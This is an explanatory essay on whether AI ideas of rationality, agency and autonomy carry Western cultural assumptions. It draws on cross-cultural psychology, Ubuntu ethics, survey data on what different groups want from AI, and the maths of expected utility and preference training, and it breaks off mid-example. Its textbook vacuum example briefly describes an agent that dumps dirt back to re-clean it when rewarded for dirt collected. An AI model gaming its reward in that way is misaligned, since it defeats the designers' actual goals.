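# Cultural assumptions about rationality, agency and autonomy in AI, and the divide between the Global North and the Global Majority

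## What is being claimed about AI, culture and the Global Majority?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research and AI ethics both rely on the ideas of rationality, agency and autonomy. Being rational means choosing what best serves one's goals. An agent acts on the environment it is in. Autonomy is an individual's control over their own life. Engineers use versions of these ideas to design machines, and philosophers and officials use them to set out which human interests a machine must respect. Some anthropologists, philosophers and policy researchers object that the ideas come from a few Western societies and fit other societies badly. Others reply that the ideas are general enough to describe anyone, or that the real problem is who owns and controls the technology.

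Most of the written guidance on AI comes from Europe and North America. In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) cite a 2020 survey of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, which found that 58 per cent began on those two continents. They argue that supposedly universal principles, such as the idea that AI should be "trustworthy" or "human-centered", carry assumptions from the richer countries where they were drafted.

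### Rationality, agency and autonomy in machines and in people

All three words have a technical meaning for machines and an older meaning for people. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, count as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators such as motors or a screen. The designer supplies a performance measure, which is a rule for scoring how the environment turns out. A rational agent then picks whichever action it expects to score highest, given what it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designer built in. (The usual way of working out that expectation, expected utility, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.)

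Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It cleans its square if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If the designer awards a point for each clean square at each moment, the machine is rational, because no other behaviour would be expected to score better. If the designer also deducts a point for every move, the same machine is irrational, because it keeps moving after both squares are clean. If the designer instead rewards the amount of dirt collected, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back on it and clean it again. Rationality in this sense is a relation between behaviour and a score that somebody else chose. A critic might therefore object to maximising any score, or only to the choice of score.

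Russell and Norvig consider a machine more autonomous the more it relies on its own experience rather than its designer's prior knowledge. More recent writers often mean something else. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without a user's involvement. They define agency separately as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, counting any impetus for action as an intention. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. A program that has many tools but stops to ask its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

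Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an "AI agent", even among the companies that sell them. In their definitions, OpenAI emphasizes independence in doing tasks on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model's control over its own processes and tools.

When applied to people, the word "autonomy" has moral stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, rather than the product of manipulation. Most accounts require both competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which often means being able to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. A program needs neither to run unattended for a week. On Feng and colleagues'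 account, asking for advice lowers a machine's autonomy by definition, whereas a woman who consults her parents before she takes a job may still be governing her own life. Philosophers who defend relational autonomy would say that her family can be part of what enables her to do so.

Ethics guidelines use agency and autonomy in their human sense, as things a person has and a machine could damage. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI made *Respect for human autonomy* a principle of its 2019 guidelines, which say that people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves" and that AI systems should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate them. The group also wanted AI to support "the user's agency", in a passage that PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces. Rationality is also applied to people, whom economists often model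 as maximisers of their own utility.

### North, South and Majority

The Global North and the Global South are groups of states and their institutions. The North is richer and more powerful than the South, and latitude is only a rough guide to membership (Australia belongs to the North). Writers on AI seldom define the terms exactly, and they disagree about where China belongs. Anthony and colleagues treat it as a Global South country with unusually many AI start-ups. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, groups it with the United States and Europe as a place where people make policies that others must live with.

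"Global Majority" refers to people who are Black, Asian, Brown or of dual heritage, those indigenous to the Global South, and those whom others have racialised as ethnic minorities. The education writer Rosemary Campbell-Stephens reportedly coined the term in 2003. In an interview with Missions Publiques, *Let's tap into overlooked or underestimated knowledge from the Global majority*, she explains that it reflects the fact that these people are most of humanity, though British officials still call them minorities.

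Anthony and colleagues use "Global Majority" for individuals and communities and "North" and "South" for states and institutions, because power is unequal within countries as well as between them. They mention commercial algorithms in American healthcare whose racial bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Classifying people only by state would miss the disadvantage these patients face, because they live in the richest state of the Global North.

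The term "Global Majority" has critics. Sunder Katwala (2025), whom the term covers, objects that a global ethnic majority exists only if one takes the very white-centred view that everyone who is not white forms a single group. The term is also not widely familiar. In a survey of ethnic minority Britons, YouGov's *More ethnic minority Britons prefer the term "ethnic minorities", and also "BAME"*, 34 per cent had heard of it. Katwala's objection matters for the argument about AI because a farmer in Peru, a banker in Mumbai and a nurse in Birmingham may all have been disadvantaged by the same racial hierarchy, but that does not mean they share an idea of what a person is.

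Psychologists also use the label WEIRD for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that supply most of their research samples. These societies overlap heavily with the Global North, but the label is meant to describe who took part in the studies.

### Two models of the self, and Ubuntu

Much of the criticism draws on the distinction between independent and interdependent selves in *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991). The paper opens with an American proverb, "the squeaky wheel gets the grease", and a Japanese one, that the nail that stands out gets pounded down. People with an independent self see themselves as separate from others, and explain what they do mainly by their own thoughts, feelings and abilities. Other people matter to them largely as an audience or a standard of comparison. People with an interdependent self see themselves as part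 of a relationship, and are guided by what they believe the others in it think and feel. They have their own opinions and talents, but regard controlling them as a mark of maturity. The related terms "individualist" and "collectivist" describe whether a society gives priority to personal choice or to the claims of family and community. Markus and Kitayama were more cautious than many who cite them. They described general tendencies, allowed that some views of the self fit neither model, and suspected that the "American" self best described white, middle-class men of Western European descent. Critics of AI cannot simply assume that the distinction has held up, because that depends on later psychological evidence.

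Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical views on which one becomes a person through relationships with others. The word means "humanness" in Zulu, Xhosa and related languages, and a common maxim holds that "a person is a person through other persons". According to Metz's *Ubuntu* (2021), these relationships require people to think of themselves as "we", pursue shared ends, and help one another for the other's sake. Metz compares this with Aristotle's ethics, in which people should also develop what is best in human nature but can do so partly through solitary achievements such as contemplation. On the African views he describes, people realize themselves only through regard for others. Hofmeyr (2025) cites the philosopher Fainos Mangena, who opposes applying the main Western moral theories in southern Africa because they put the individual at the centre. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality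 to Relationality* (2020) extends the argument to AI, which Mhlambi thinks has depended on a Western view of the person as a rational being. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, the paper's main conclusion is that the harms of automated decision-making are fundamentally violations of relational personhood.

### Where a cultural assumption can enter

Cultural assumptions may enter AI through the formal theory of the agent, which separates a single decision-maker from an environment that includes everyone else. Russell and Norvig, for example, list pedestrians and customers as part of an automated taxi's environment, along with the roads. This may be a harmless convention, since the designer can still score the taxi on its passengers' comfort and safety, or it may build the assumption of an independent self into the theory. The question has to be settled mathematically.

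Some of the criticism concerns written ethics principles. Rules on personal data, for instance, often rest on individual consent, where people are told what will happen to their data and each person decides whether to agree. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) objects that data about one person affects others too, and that AI finds patterns across whole populations, so individuals cannot fully exercise the relevant rights alone. Ubuntu and feminist ethics would instead treat privacy as a matter of the integrity of relationships. Accepting that proposal does not require changing the formal theory of rational agents.

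Finally, a language model can pick up a cultural slant that nobody wrote down. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant, so the developer usually trains it further on examples of good answers. The next stage is preference training, in which the model produces several answers to one request, human raters (or another model used in their place) pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model towards similar answers.

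Culture can enter a model through its training text, its raters, and the instructions the raters follow. *Global AI Cultures* attributes cultural bias mainly to the text, which is predominantly English and Anglo-American. It argues that most models therefore work better in English and may reflect other societies poorly. The column also warns against reducing a culture to a stereotype. For example, Western writers often present affection for robots as peculiarly Japanese, although people elsewhere form the same attachments.

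The remedy depends on which of these places a critic has in mind. A company could rewrite its principles in terms of Ubuntu and still train its model on the same text with the same raters. It could also recruit raters from fifty countries without changing the decision theory.

### Origin, fit and harm

Critics of the ideas about rationality, agency and autonomy used in AI often make three claims together. The origin claim is that these ideas began in the West. The fit claim is that they describe people well only in some societies. The harm claim is that applying them elsewhere makes people worse off. Schmer-Galunder (2026) makes all three in *Culture in the Code*, the fullest recent statement of the criticism. She calls it Western-centric to treat rationality as utility optimisation and persons as bounded individuals. She says most societies in history have understood persons as relational,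 and warns that AI built on the wrong assumptions may destroy the practices that give people's values their meaning.

Claims about origin, fit and harm each need a different kind of evidence. For origin, the evidence is historical. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the high value that Western thought places on individual autonomy a distinctly modern development, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds older roots in Plato and Aristotle, who prized the rule of reason over the rest of the soul. This is decent evidence that the ideas have a Western history, but to show that they have only a Western history, one would have to look for them in Indian, Chinese, African and other traditions and fail to find them. Claims about fit need evidence of how people in a given society actually think and choose, and claims about harm need evidence of what happened to those people after a system came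 into use.

A case from South African law shows that a claim about where an idea originated can be true without supporting a claim about whether it fits elsewhere. A written bill of rights that judges enforce is a legal device with English and American origins, and South Africa adopted one after apartheid. Metz reports that when the country's Constitutional Court considered the death penalty, the judges appealed to ubuntu in finding that executions were inconsistent with the right to life and the human dignity that the Bill of Rights protects. The imported device and a local ethic together spared people who might have been hanged. A critic could reply that the judges had to reread the right through ubuntu before it fitted. The critic may be right, but that is an argument about fit, and the device's origins do not support it.

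An AI system's failure abroad is also weak evidence of cultural assumptions unless the cause is known. Anthony and colleagues describe how Tanzania's government tried to use AI to decide which roads to repair. The existing algorithms performed poorly because they had been trained on smooth American and European roads, while more than 95 per cent of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt roads. The government and a team of scientists labelled a local dataset by hand and trained a new algorithm from scratch. Ideas about rationality, agency or autonomy did not cause the original failure.

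## Do people in different societies understand agency differently, and want different things from AI?

The claim that Western ideas of agency fit other societies badly is partly about psychology, and psychologists have been testing it for more than thirty years. On average, East Asians and North Americans differ in how much attention they pay to context. Whether they differ in how independent they think they are depends on which countries are compared and which questions people answer. Far fewer studies have examined what people want from AI. The most direct one found large differences between Chinese and European American respondents, but it cannot show that different ideas of agency caused them.

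### Acting from within and acting in response

Markus and Kitayama's two models of the self also imply that people with an independent self act on their environment, while people with an interdependent self adjust to it. Adjusting is still something a person does, so the theory describes two kinds of agency and does not rank people by how much they have.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up in Japan or the United States, so some try to reproduce the cultural difference for a few minutes in a laboratory. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) describes experiments in which Wendi Gardner and colleagues had people read a short paragraph and circle the pronouns. Circling "I", "me" and "myself" made people think of themselves more as separate individuals, while circling "we", "us" and "ourselves" made them think of themselves more as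 members of a group. The same person can evidently hold both views of themselves, and a trivial task can shift the balance between them. However, these experiments cannot establish that a Japanese upbringing works in the same way.

The psychologist Richard Nisbett and several collaborators extended the contrast from the self to thinking in general. Analytic thinkers pick out an object, categorize it and apply a rule to it, while holistic thinkers attend to the whole scene and the relationships within it. In a 2001 experiment, Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett showed American and Japanese students animated underwater scenes and asked them to describe what they had seen. The Japanese students said more about the background and how things in the scene were related. The students then had to pick out creatures they had seen before. The Japanese students did better when a creature appeared against its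 original background than against a new one, whereas changing the background made little difference to the Americans.

This difference matters for agency because it also shapes how people explain one another's behaviour. When a man shouts at a clerk, an analytic thinker will tend to conclude that he is bad-tempered, while a holistic thinker will tend to wonder what the clerk did or what sort of day the man has had.

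In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan used findings of this kind to criticise psychology itself, in a paper that made the label WEIRD famous. They reported that 96 per cent of psychological samples came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's population. They also argued that people in these countries are often outliers, so results from American undergraduates may be a poor guide to people in general. Papers at the main conference for research on how people use computers also relied mostly on WEIRD samples, according to a review cited in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

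The WEIRD critique is a good reason to distrust universal claims based on Western data, but not to assume that everyone outside the West is alike. *Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy* (Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, 2016) cites the 2010 paper as an example of the habit of contrasting the West with everyone else while saying little about differences within the non-Western majority.

### What happened when psychologists measured it

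Oyserman and colleagues tested whether European Americans are unusually individualist and unusually low in collectivism, as most of the field had assumed. They pooled 83 studies, 50 of which compared North Americans with people in other countries. They expressed each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, and called a gap below 0.4 small and one above 0.7 large. The table gives some of their results. A positive number means that the North Americans scored higher.

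| Compared with | Gap in individualism | Gap in collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| India | 0.29 | −0.56 |
| Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 (not reliably different from zero) |
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Germany | 0.01 (not reliably different from zero) | 0.07 (not reliably different from zero) |

China and Taiwan fit the theory, but Japan does not. Japanese respondents were only slightly less individualist than North Americans and, if anything, slightly less collectivist. Puerto Ricans were more individualist than Americans, by 0.31. Within the United States, European Americans were no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos. More than 80 per cent of the studies used undergraduates, who may be more individualist than other people in their countries, so the true gaps could be wider.

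The results also depended heavily on the wording of the questionnaires, which the authors sorted into 27 types. Americans scored 0.49 higher than Japanese respondents on individualism when the scale included items about being unique, but 0.66 lower when it didn't. Items about asking for advice, such as "Before making a decision, I always consult with others", tended to shrink or even reverse the gap in collectivism. A designer who assumed that collectivists consult their families and individualists decide alone would therefore be relying on one of the weaker markers of the difference.

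Fiske (2002), in *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, argued that if small changes of scale or sample produce such different results, then the concepts of individualism and collectivism are themselves in doubt. Defenders of the theory can answer that the problem lies in the questionnaires. A study Nisbett worked on suggested that people rate themselves against their neighbours, so a little individualism stands out in China and earns a high score. Kitayama and other colleagues proposed that direct questions may be unable to capture the difference at all, because so much of culture lies in habits that people do not notice.

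They could be right. But Vignoles and colleagues object that researchers who blame the measure whenever a prediction fails have made their theory impossible to refute. They note that the usual scales contain few reversed items, so a person who tends to agree with everything scores high on both independence and interdependence, and that this tendency varies across nations. To address this, they developed a new questionnaire with 2,924 students in 16 nations and tested it on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations.

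The answers varied along seven dimensions, rather than one or two running from independent to interdependent. These include whether people see themselves as different from others or similar to them, whether they direct themselves or are open to influence, and whether they express themselves or keep the peace. A society can be at the independent end of one dimension and the interdependent end of another. Western groups were not independent on every dimension. According to LibreTexts' *Beyond East and West Differences*, a textbook summary of the study, they were below average on self-reliance and high on commitment to others.

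Latin America, home to several hundred million people, is the clearest counterexample to a simple contrast between collectivist and independent societies. According to *Outside the "Cultural Binary"* (2022), Latin American societies value collectivism at least as strongly as East Asian societies with a Confucian heritage, yet they encourage most forms of independent selfhood at least as strongly as Western societies do. A society's collectivism is therefore not enough to show that its people do not see themselves as independent agents.

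Recent data from the United States and China show a modest difference in the expected direction. *Explaining differences in self-focused and other-involved public health preventive behaviors* (2024) reports that, on a seven-point scale, Americans averaged 5.44 on independence and Chinese respondents 5.28, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. On interdependence, Americans averaged 4.99 and Chinese respondents 5.40, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. Both groups were well above the midpoint on both scales, and the Chinese respondents rated themselves almost as independent as interdependent. The Chinese answers to the interdependence items were only moderately consistent with one another, with a reliability just below what Oyserman and colleagues required of a good scale.

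The evidence on thinking style has held up better than the evidence on self-description. Oyserman and colleagues found large effects on how people explain behaviour and on cognitive style. Oyserman and Lee (2008), summarising the same body of work, call the effects on relationships and cognition moderate to large and those on the content of the self-concept small. But much of the research on how people explain behaviour compares Americans with Koreans, and on the pooled figures Koreans are no more collectivist than Americans. So the difference in thinking may be real, but the usual explanation, collectivism, may be wrong.

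Averages also hide most of the variation between people. Americans and Chinese differ by 0.66 on collectivism, but if scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of Americans are still more collectivist than the average Chinese respondent. Ge and colleagues note that some regions of China are more independent than others. Cultures change too. Geert Hofstede, whose survey of one multinational's employees in 39 nations made individualism a popular measure, found that Japanese workers became more individualist within a few years. He warned that his national scores could not explain the behaviour of individuals, but many later researchers used them for that anyway.

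### What Chinese, European American and African American respondents wanted from AI

Ge and colleagues, who include Hazel Markus, asked whether these models of the self also shape what people want from AI. They reasoned that AI is part of a person's environment. They therefore expected people who see the environment as a background for their own action to want AI that stays in the background, under their control. They expected people who think it is right for the environment to act on them to be more willing to have AI that takes the initiative, and to care more about their connection with it.

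They first ran a pilot study with 131 European American, 121 African American and 121 Chinese participants to check that the groups differed as the theory requires. Each participant chose one of seven pictures to show how a person and the environment should ideally influence each other. The environment included other people and social norms as well as physical objects. Each picture had two arrows, one from the person to the environment and one back, and their sizes varied from picture to picture. The scale ran from 1, where the environment strongly influences the person, to 7, where the person strongly influences the environment. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The Chinese group differed reliably from both American groups, which did not differ reliably from each other.

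The main study used new participants, of whom 127 were European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese. Each read a short general description of AI and then a randomly assigned scenario about one of six future systems. The systems managed a home, looked after people's well-being, analysed team meetings, helped people learn, monitored endangered species or detected errors on an assembly line. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and how important it was to feel connected to it.

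| Average answer | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred capacity to influence (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 |

Chinese respondents rated control 0.49 points lower than European Americans did, and connection 1.20 points higher. They still wanted control, since their rating of 3.72 was well above the midpoint of the scale. African Americans' ratings were close to European Americans' on control and between the other two groups' on connection.

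The last row of the table comes from nine forced choices between a more passive AI and one with more capacity to influence people. Each answer scored 1 or 2, so the averages convert directly into percentages. Asked whether their ideal AI would have autonomy or little of it, 28 per cent of European Americans chose autonomy, against 48 per cent of African Americans and 76 per cent of Chinese respondents. For an AI with feelings and emotions, the figures were 24, 44 and 82 per cent. In the Chinese group, 59 per cent wanted an AI that needs care from people as well as giving it, compared with 17 per cent of European Americans. An AI that interacts with people on its own terms was preferred by 52 per cent of the Chinese group, compared with a fifth of each American group.

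These differences are big but not equally strong. Group membership accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers about control, 17 per cent for connection and 33 per cent for the nine choices. The result for control is therefore the weakest, although it matters most to the argument about Western ideas of agency.

This finding is also the easiest to explain away, because Ge and colleagues measured control and connection with a single question each, so the answers depend on how people read one sentence and use one scale. If Chinese respondents avoided the ends of the scale, that could explain why their answers on control were lower and closer to the middle, but not why they averaged well above the midpoint on connection while European Americans averaged below it. A general tendency to agree would have raised both scores, so it doesn't explain the results either.

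The groups also differed in age, gender and income. The Chinese participants had an average age of 32, against 40 for European Americans and 37 for African Americans. Seventy per cent of the Chinese participants were men, compared with fewer than half of the European Americans, and they placed higher on the income scale for their own country. When the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, the gaps between Chinese and European American respondents hardly changed, at 0.44 for control and 1.25 for connection. Age and income predicted almost nothing once the model included cultural group. This makes it less likely that demographic differences explain the gaps, but the adjustment has little data to rely on where the groups barely overlap, and the spread of ages suggests that the sample probably included few Chinese people over fifty.

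All the participants came from online survey platforms. The researchers recruited the Chinese participants in Beijing, though they came from various regions. A third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans, but including those who failed did not change the results. The Chinese participants were fairly young and fairly well-off people who take online surveys, and other people in China, such as farmers in Gansu, might want something different from AI.

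The argument also has a more basic gap. The pilot measured ideas about the self and the environment in one set of people, and the main study measured wishes about AI in another, so nobody checked whether the people who favoured a powerful environment also wanted connection with AI. A statistical analysis did suggest that the weight people put on control and connection partly explains the group difference in the nine choices, but those weights are themselves opinions about AI rather than ideas about the self or the environment. The results for African Americans add to the doubt, because this group was statistically indistinguishable from European Americans in the pilot but rated connection half a point higher in the main study. Something the pilot did not measure must contribute to that difference.

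Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that stated wishes may not predict how people behave with a real product. They argue that much American work on AI concentrates on keeping humans in control because of an independent model of the self, and that designers could aim for connection instead. They suggest experiments such as giving AI systems "needs" to make the relationship more mutual. Their data support the claim that some people care more than others about putting control above everything else, but give little support to the idea that Chinese users would be happy to do without it.

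### Ethical principles and trust

In a larger study, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to make trade-offs between ethical principles for AI. Each participant imagined using an AI system for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and then chose 11 times between two versions of it. Each version displayed four principles, such as privacy or dignity, from a list of 11 that recur in AI ethics documents.

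The researchers used the choices to estimate a weight for each principle. In their model, a system's appeal is the sum of its principles' weights, and the probability that a person chooses system A over system B is e^A / (e^A + e^B), where A and B are those sums. Privacy had the highest weight, 0.226, followed by fairness and transparency. Freedom and autonomy ranked ninth of the 11, at 0.049. Solidarity ranked last, and its weight was set at zero. If two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, the model predicts that about 56 per cent of people would choose the one with privacy. If the first system offered freedom and autonomy instead of privacy, the predicted share would be about 51 per cent.

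Chinese respondents gave freedom and autonomy significantly less weight than the whole sample did. This is weak support for Ge and colleagues, because the same respondents also gave less weight to privacy, fairness, trust, responsibility and the avoidance of harm. Caring less about every principle and choosing less consistently both produce smaller weights, so the two are hard to separate with a model of this type. And if Chinese users wanted AI to serve relationships, one would expect them to care more about solidarity, but they did not, and people in all four countries put it at or near the bottom.

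The researchers then ignored nationality and grouped people by the pattern of their choices. This produced four groups and fitted the data better than a model that took account of country and type of use. The largest group, 47 per cent of the sample, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Chinese respondents were more likely to belong to it, but it had members in every country. In this experiment, differences between people in the same country were a better guide for designers than the idea of a typical "Chinese user" or "German user".

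*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports the survey closest to the Ubuntu argument. Its 157 respondents had grown up in 25 African countries and worked with AI, studied it or had another professional interest in it. They overwhelmingly agreed that people must always consider their families, neighbours and colleagues, because "No one makes it on their own in life". They divided over a second statement, that every person has the right to do whatever they want and should not consider how the community might judge them. Among respondents from Namibia 55 per cent agreed, as did 53 per cent of those from South Africa, but 83 per cent of those from Zambia, 60 per cent from Ethiopia and 52 per cent from Nigeria disagreed.

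So at least some Namibians and South Africans seem to have endorsed both statements. This counts against treating relational and individualist ethics as opposites, and it fits the finding that people can score high on both. The national percentages are unreliable because the authors compared every country with more than five respondents, and the second statement combines a claim about rights with one about other people's opinions. No one asked Europeans or Americans about the same statements, and many of them would presumably also agree that no one makes it on their own.

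The open answers are more distinctive. Many respondents said trust meant good intentions, loyalty and having one's interests at heart, and some described it as mutual. One called it "reciprocity, a two-way relation". In AI ethics, by contrast, a trustworthy system is usually one that performs reliably and can explain its results. According to the paper, the words used to translate "trust" also differ in meaning. The Yoruba term, *gbekele*, means dependability, while the Tswana term, *tshepa*, means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. If trust depends on goodwill, then it depends on who runs the system and whether they care what happens to its users, and making the model more accurate will not earn it.

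Trust also varied with where people lived. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 said they would trust AI that a local doctor or a national hospital used, compared with 16 of the 46 who had moved abroad. Those who had moved agreed more strongly that African culture and traditions guided their values, so their lower trust cannot come from having abandoned those values. The authors suspect that emigrants know more about racial discrimination in medicine overseas. Nine in ten respondents had a university degree and most had links to two workshops on trust in AI, so the results can't be taken to represent African opinion at large.

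### Wanting connection with AI and expecting good things from it

Public opinion surveys regularly find that people in much of Asia are more positive about AI than people in English-speaking countries. This is not necessarily further evidence that cultures understand agency differently, because a person can be optimistic about AI and still want it to remain a tool, or want it as a companion and be nervous about what companies will do with it.

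The broadest recent figures come from Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries. On average, 51 per cent of people said that products and services using AI made them excited, and 50 per cent said they made them nervous. Ipsos asked about the two feelings separately, and often the same people reported both. In Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), an edition of the same survey, people under 35 were the most likely to be excited and also the most likely to be nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62 per cent of Britons were nervous and 29 per cent excited, and that the other anxious countries were also English-speaking: the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

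Other surveys give a slightly different balance. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found more people concerned than excited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of people worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. Southeast Asia was among the most optimistic regions.

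These questions don't cover what sort of relationship people want with a machine, and the answers may depend more on people's economic circumstances than on how they understand the self. In the previous year's survey, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, excitement about AI seemed to be higher in countries with a better economic outlook. People whose incomes have risen along with new technology have a good reason to welcome more of it, whatever their view of the self.

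Japan shows why excitement and anxiety about AI need to be considered separately. The theory implies that Japan should resemble China. PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of Japanese respondents in the 2026 survey were excited about AI products and 31 per cent were anxious. They were a little less excited than the world average and far less nervous, which distinguishes them from both the enthusiasts and the British.

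Optimism could account for part of what Ge and colleagues found. Someone who expects AI to turn out well has less reason to want control over it and more reason to let it act by itself. The researchers adjusted for how familiar people were with AI but did not ask how optimistic they were about it. Carroll and colleagues measured general attitudes to AI and found that these made no significant difference to which ethical principles people preferred. This is mild evidence that what people want from AI can be independent of how they feel about it.

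Some of the nine choices are also hard to explain by optimism. Most of the Chinese respondents wanted a machine that needs looking after, and believing that AI will be good for the economy is no reason to want one. Researchers could test this better by asking the same people about their hopes for AI, their idea of the self and the relationship they would like with a machine. Japan, which Ge and colleagues did not sample, would be a good place to do this because excitement about AI there is only average.

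## What idea of a rational agent is built into AI, and is it a Western one?

AI researchers took their idea of a rational agent from a mathematical theory of choice with roots in Western economics and philosophy. The theory does not assume that people are selfish or see themselves as separate from their families, so a common cultural objection to it fails. It does assume that people can rank any two options, and developers usually apply it by merging many people's judgements into one score. Both the assumption and the merging can harm people, in the West as well as outside it.

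### Expected utility and its axioms

Suppose a young woman has to choose between a job in the capital and staying to help run her parents' shop. She thinks the job has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a successful career and a 40 per cent chance of ending in dismissal and debt. The successful career is her best outcome, so it gets a utility of 100, and dismissal and debt, her worst, gets 0. To place the shop on the same scale, we ask her what chance of success would make the job exactly as attractive as the shop. If she says 55 per cent, the shop has a utility of 55. The expected utility of the job is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, more than the shop's 55, so she should take the job.

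In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this method can represent the preferences of anyone who obeys four rules, or axioms. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique from within the field, list them. In plain words, they are:

- Completeness: given any two options, including gambles, she prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
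- Transitivity: if she prefers the job to the shop, and the shop to a college course, she prefers the job to the course.
- Continuity: her preferences shift gradually as the probabilities change, so no outcome is so terrible that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: if she prefers the job to the shop, she also prefers a coin toss between the job and some prize to a coin toss between the shop and the same prize.

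The usual defence of the axioms of rational choice is that people who break them can lose out by their own standards. Suppose a woman prefers taking a job to running a shop, running the shop to taking a course, and taking the course to taking the job. A trader who controlled all three options could charge her a small fee for each swap until she was back with her original option and had less money. This argument does not depend on a distinctively European value, since hardly anyone wants to pay to end up with what they already had.

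Now suppose the woman cares about her parents' welfare as much as her own, and puts theirs at 20 if she leaves and 50 if she stays. The job is then worth 60 + 20 = 80 and the shop 55 + 50 = 105, so she should stay. She could also give weight to a promise she made to her grandmother, or to what the neighbours will think. The mathematics is the same as before, and nothing in the axioms requires an independent self. Russell and Norvig separate the agent from an environment that contains everyone else, but that is harmless in itself, because the designer can give anything in the environment as much weight as they like.

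The theory is so flexible that it gives little guidance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many kinds of behaviour, including doing nothing at all, maximise some utility function. They also cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that a person's choices alone cannot reveal what the person wants, because the same choices fit many combinations of goals and mistakes. An AI system that observes the woman staying at home might conclude that she cares about her parents, or that she wanted the career and lost her nerve. Her behaviour fits both explanations, so the system's conclusion depends on what its designer assumed. A designer who assumes that adults put their careers first will build a system that treats her loyalty as a mistake.

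### Reward and preference training

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the views that apply this theory to AI "preferentist". On these views, people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and a rational agent maximises expected utility. These views also hold that a machine should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or their combined preferences if it serves many people.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and learns the behaviour that earns the highest total. Adding up rewards step by step requires a stronger assumption than the four axioms. Each reward normally depends only on the current situation and action, so it cannot easily reflect the value of keeping a promise unless the designer records the promise as part of the situation. Many family obligations also depend on past events. What a daughter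 owes her parents, for example, may depend on what they did for her twenty years ago. Engineers can get around this problem, for instance with reward rules that keep track of relevant past events, so the limitation comes from common designs and not from utility theory itself.

Preference training applies the same idea to language models. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is:

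P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Carroll and colleagues used this formula for people's choices between AI systems. If the two scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 to 88 per cent. The formula is a special case of what AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, which treats people as maximisers who make random errors, and who make them more often when the options are close in value.

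The developer infers the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, usually by training a second model, called a reward model, to assign those scores. The developer then adjusts the language model to favour answers with high scores. A method called direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model but rests on the same assumption about how scores relate to choices.

### When raters disagree about a family decision

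Suppose the woman asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A is that it is her life and she should choose what she wants. Answer B is that she should talk to her parents and look for a decision the whole family can accept. The developer shows both answers to 100 raters, 70 from a group that mostly favours individual choice and 30 from a group that mostly favours deciding together.

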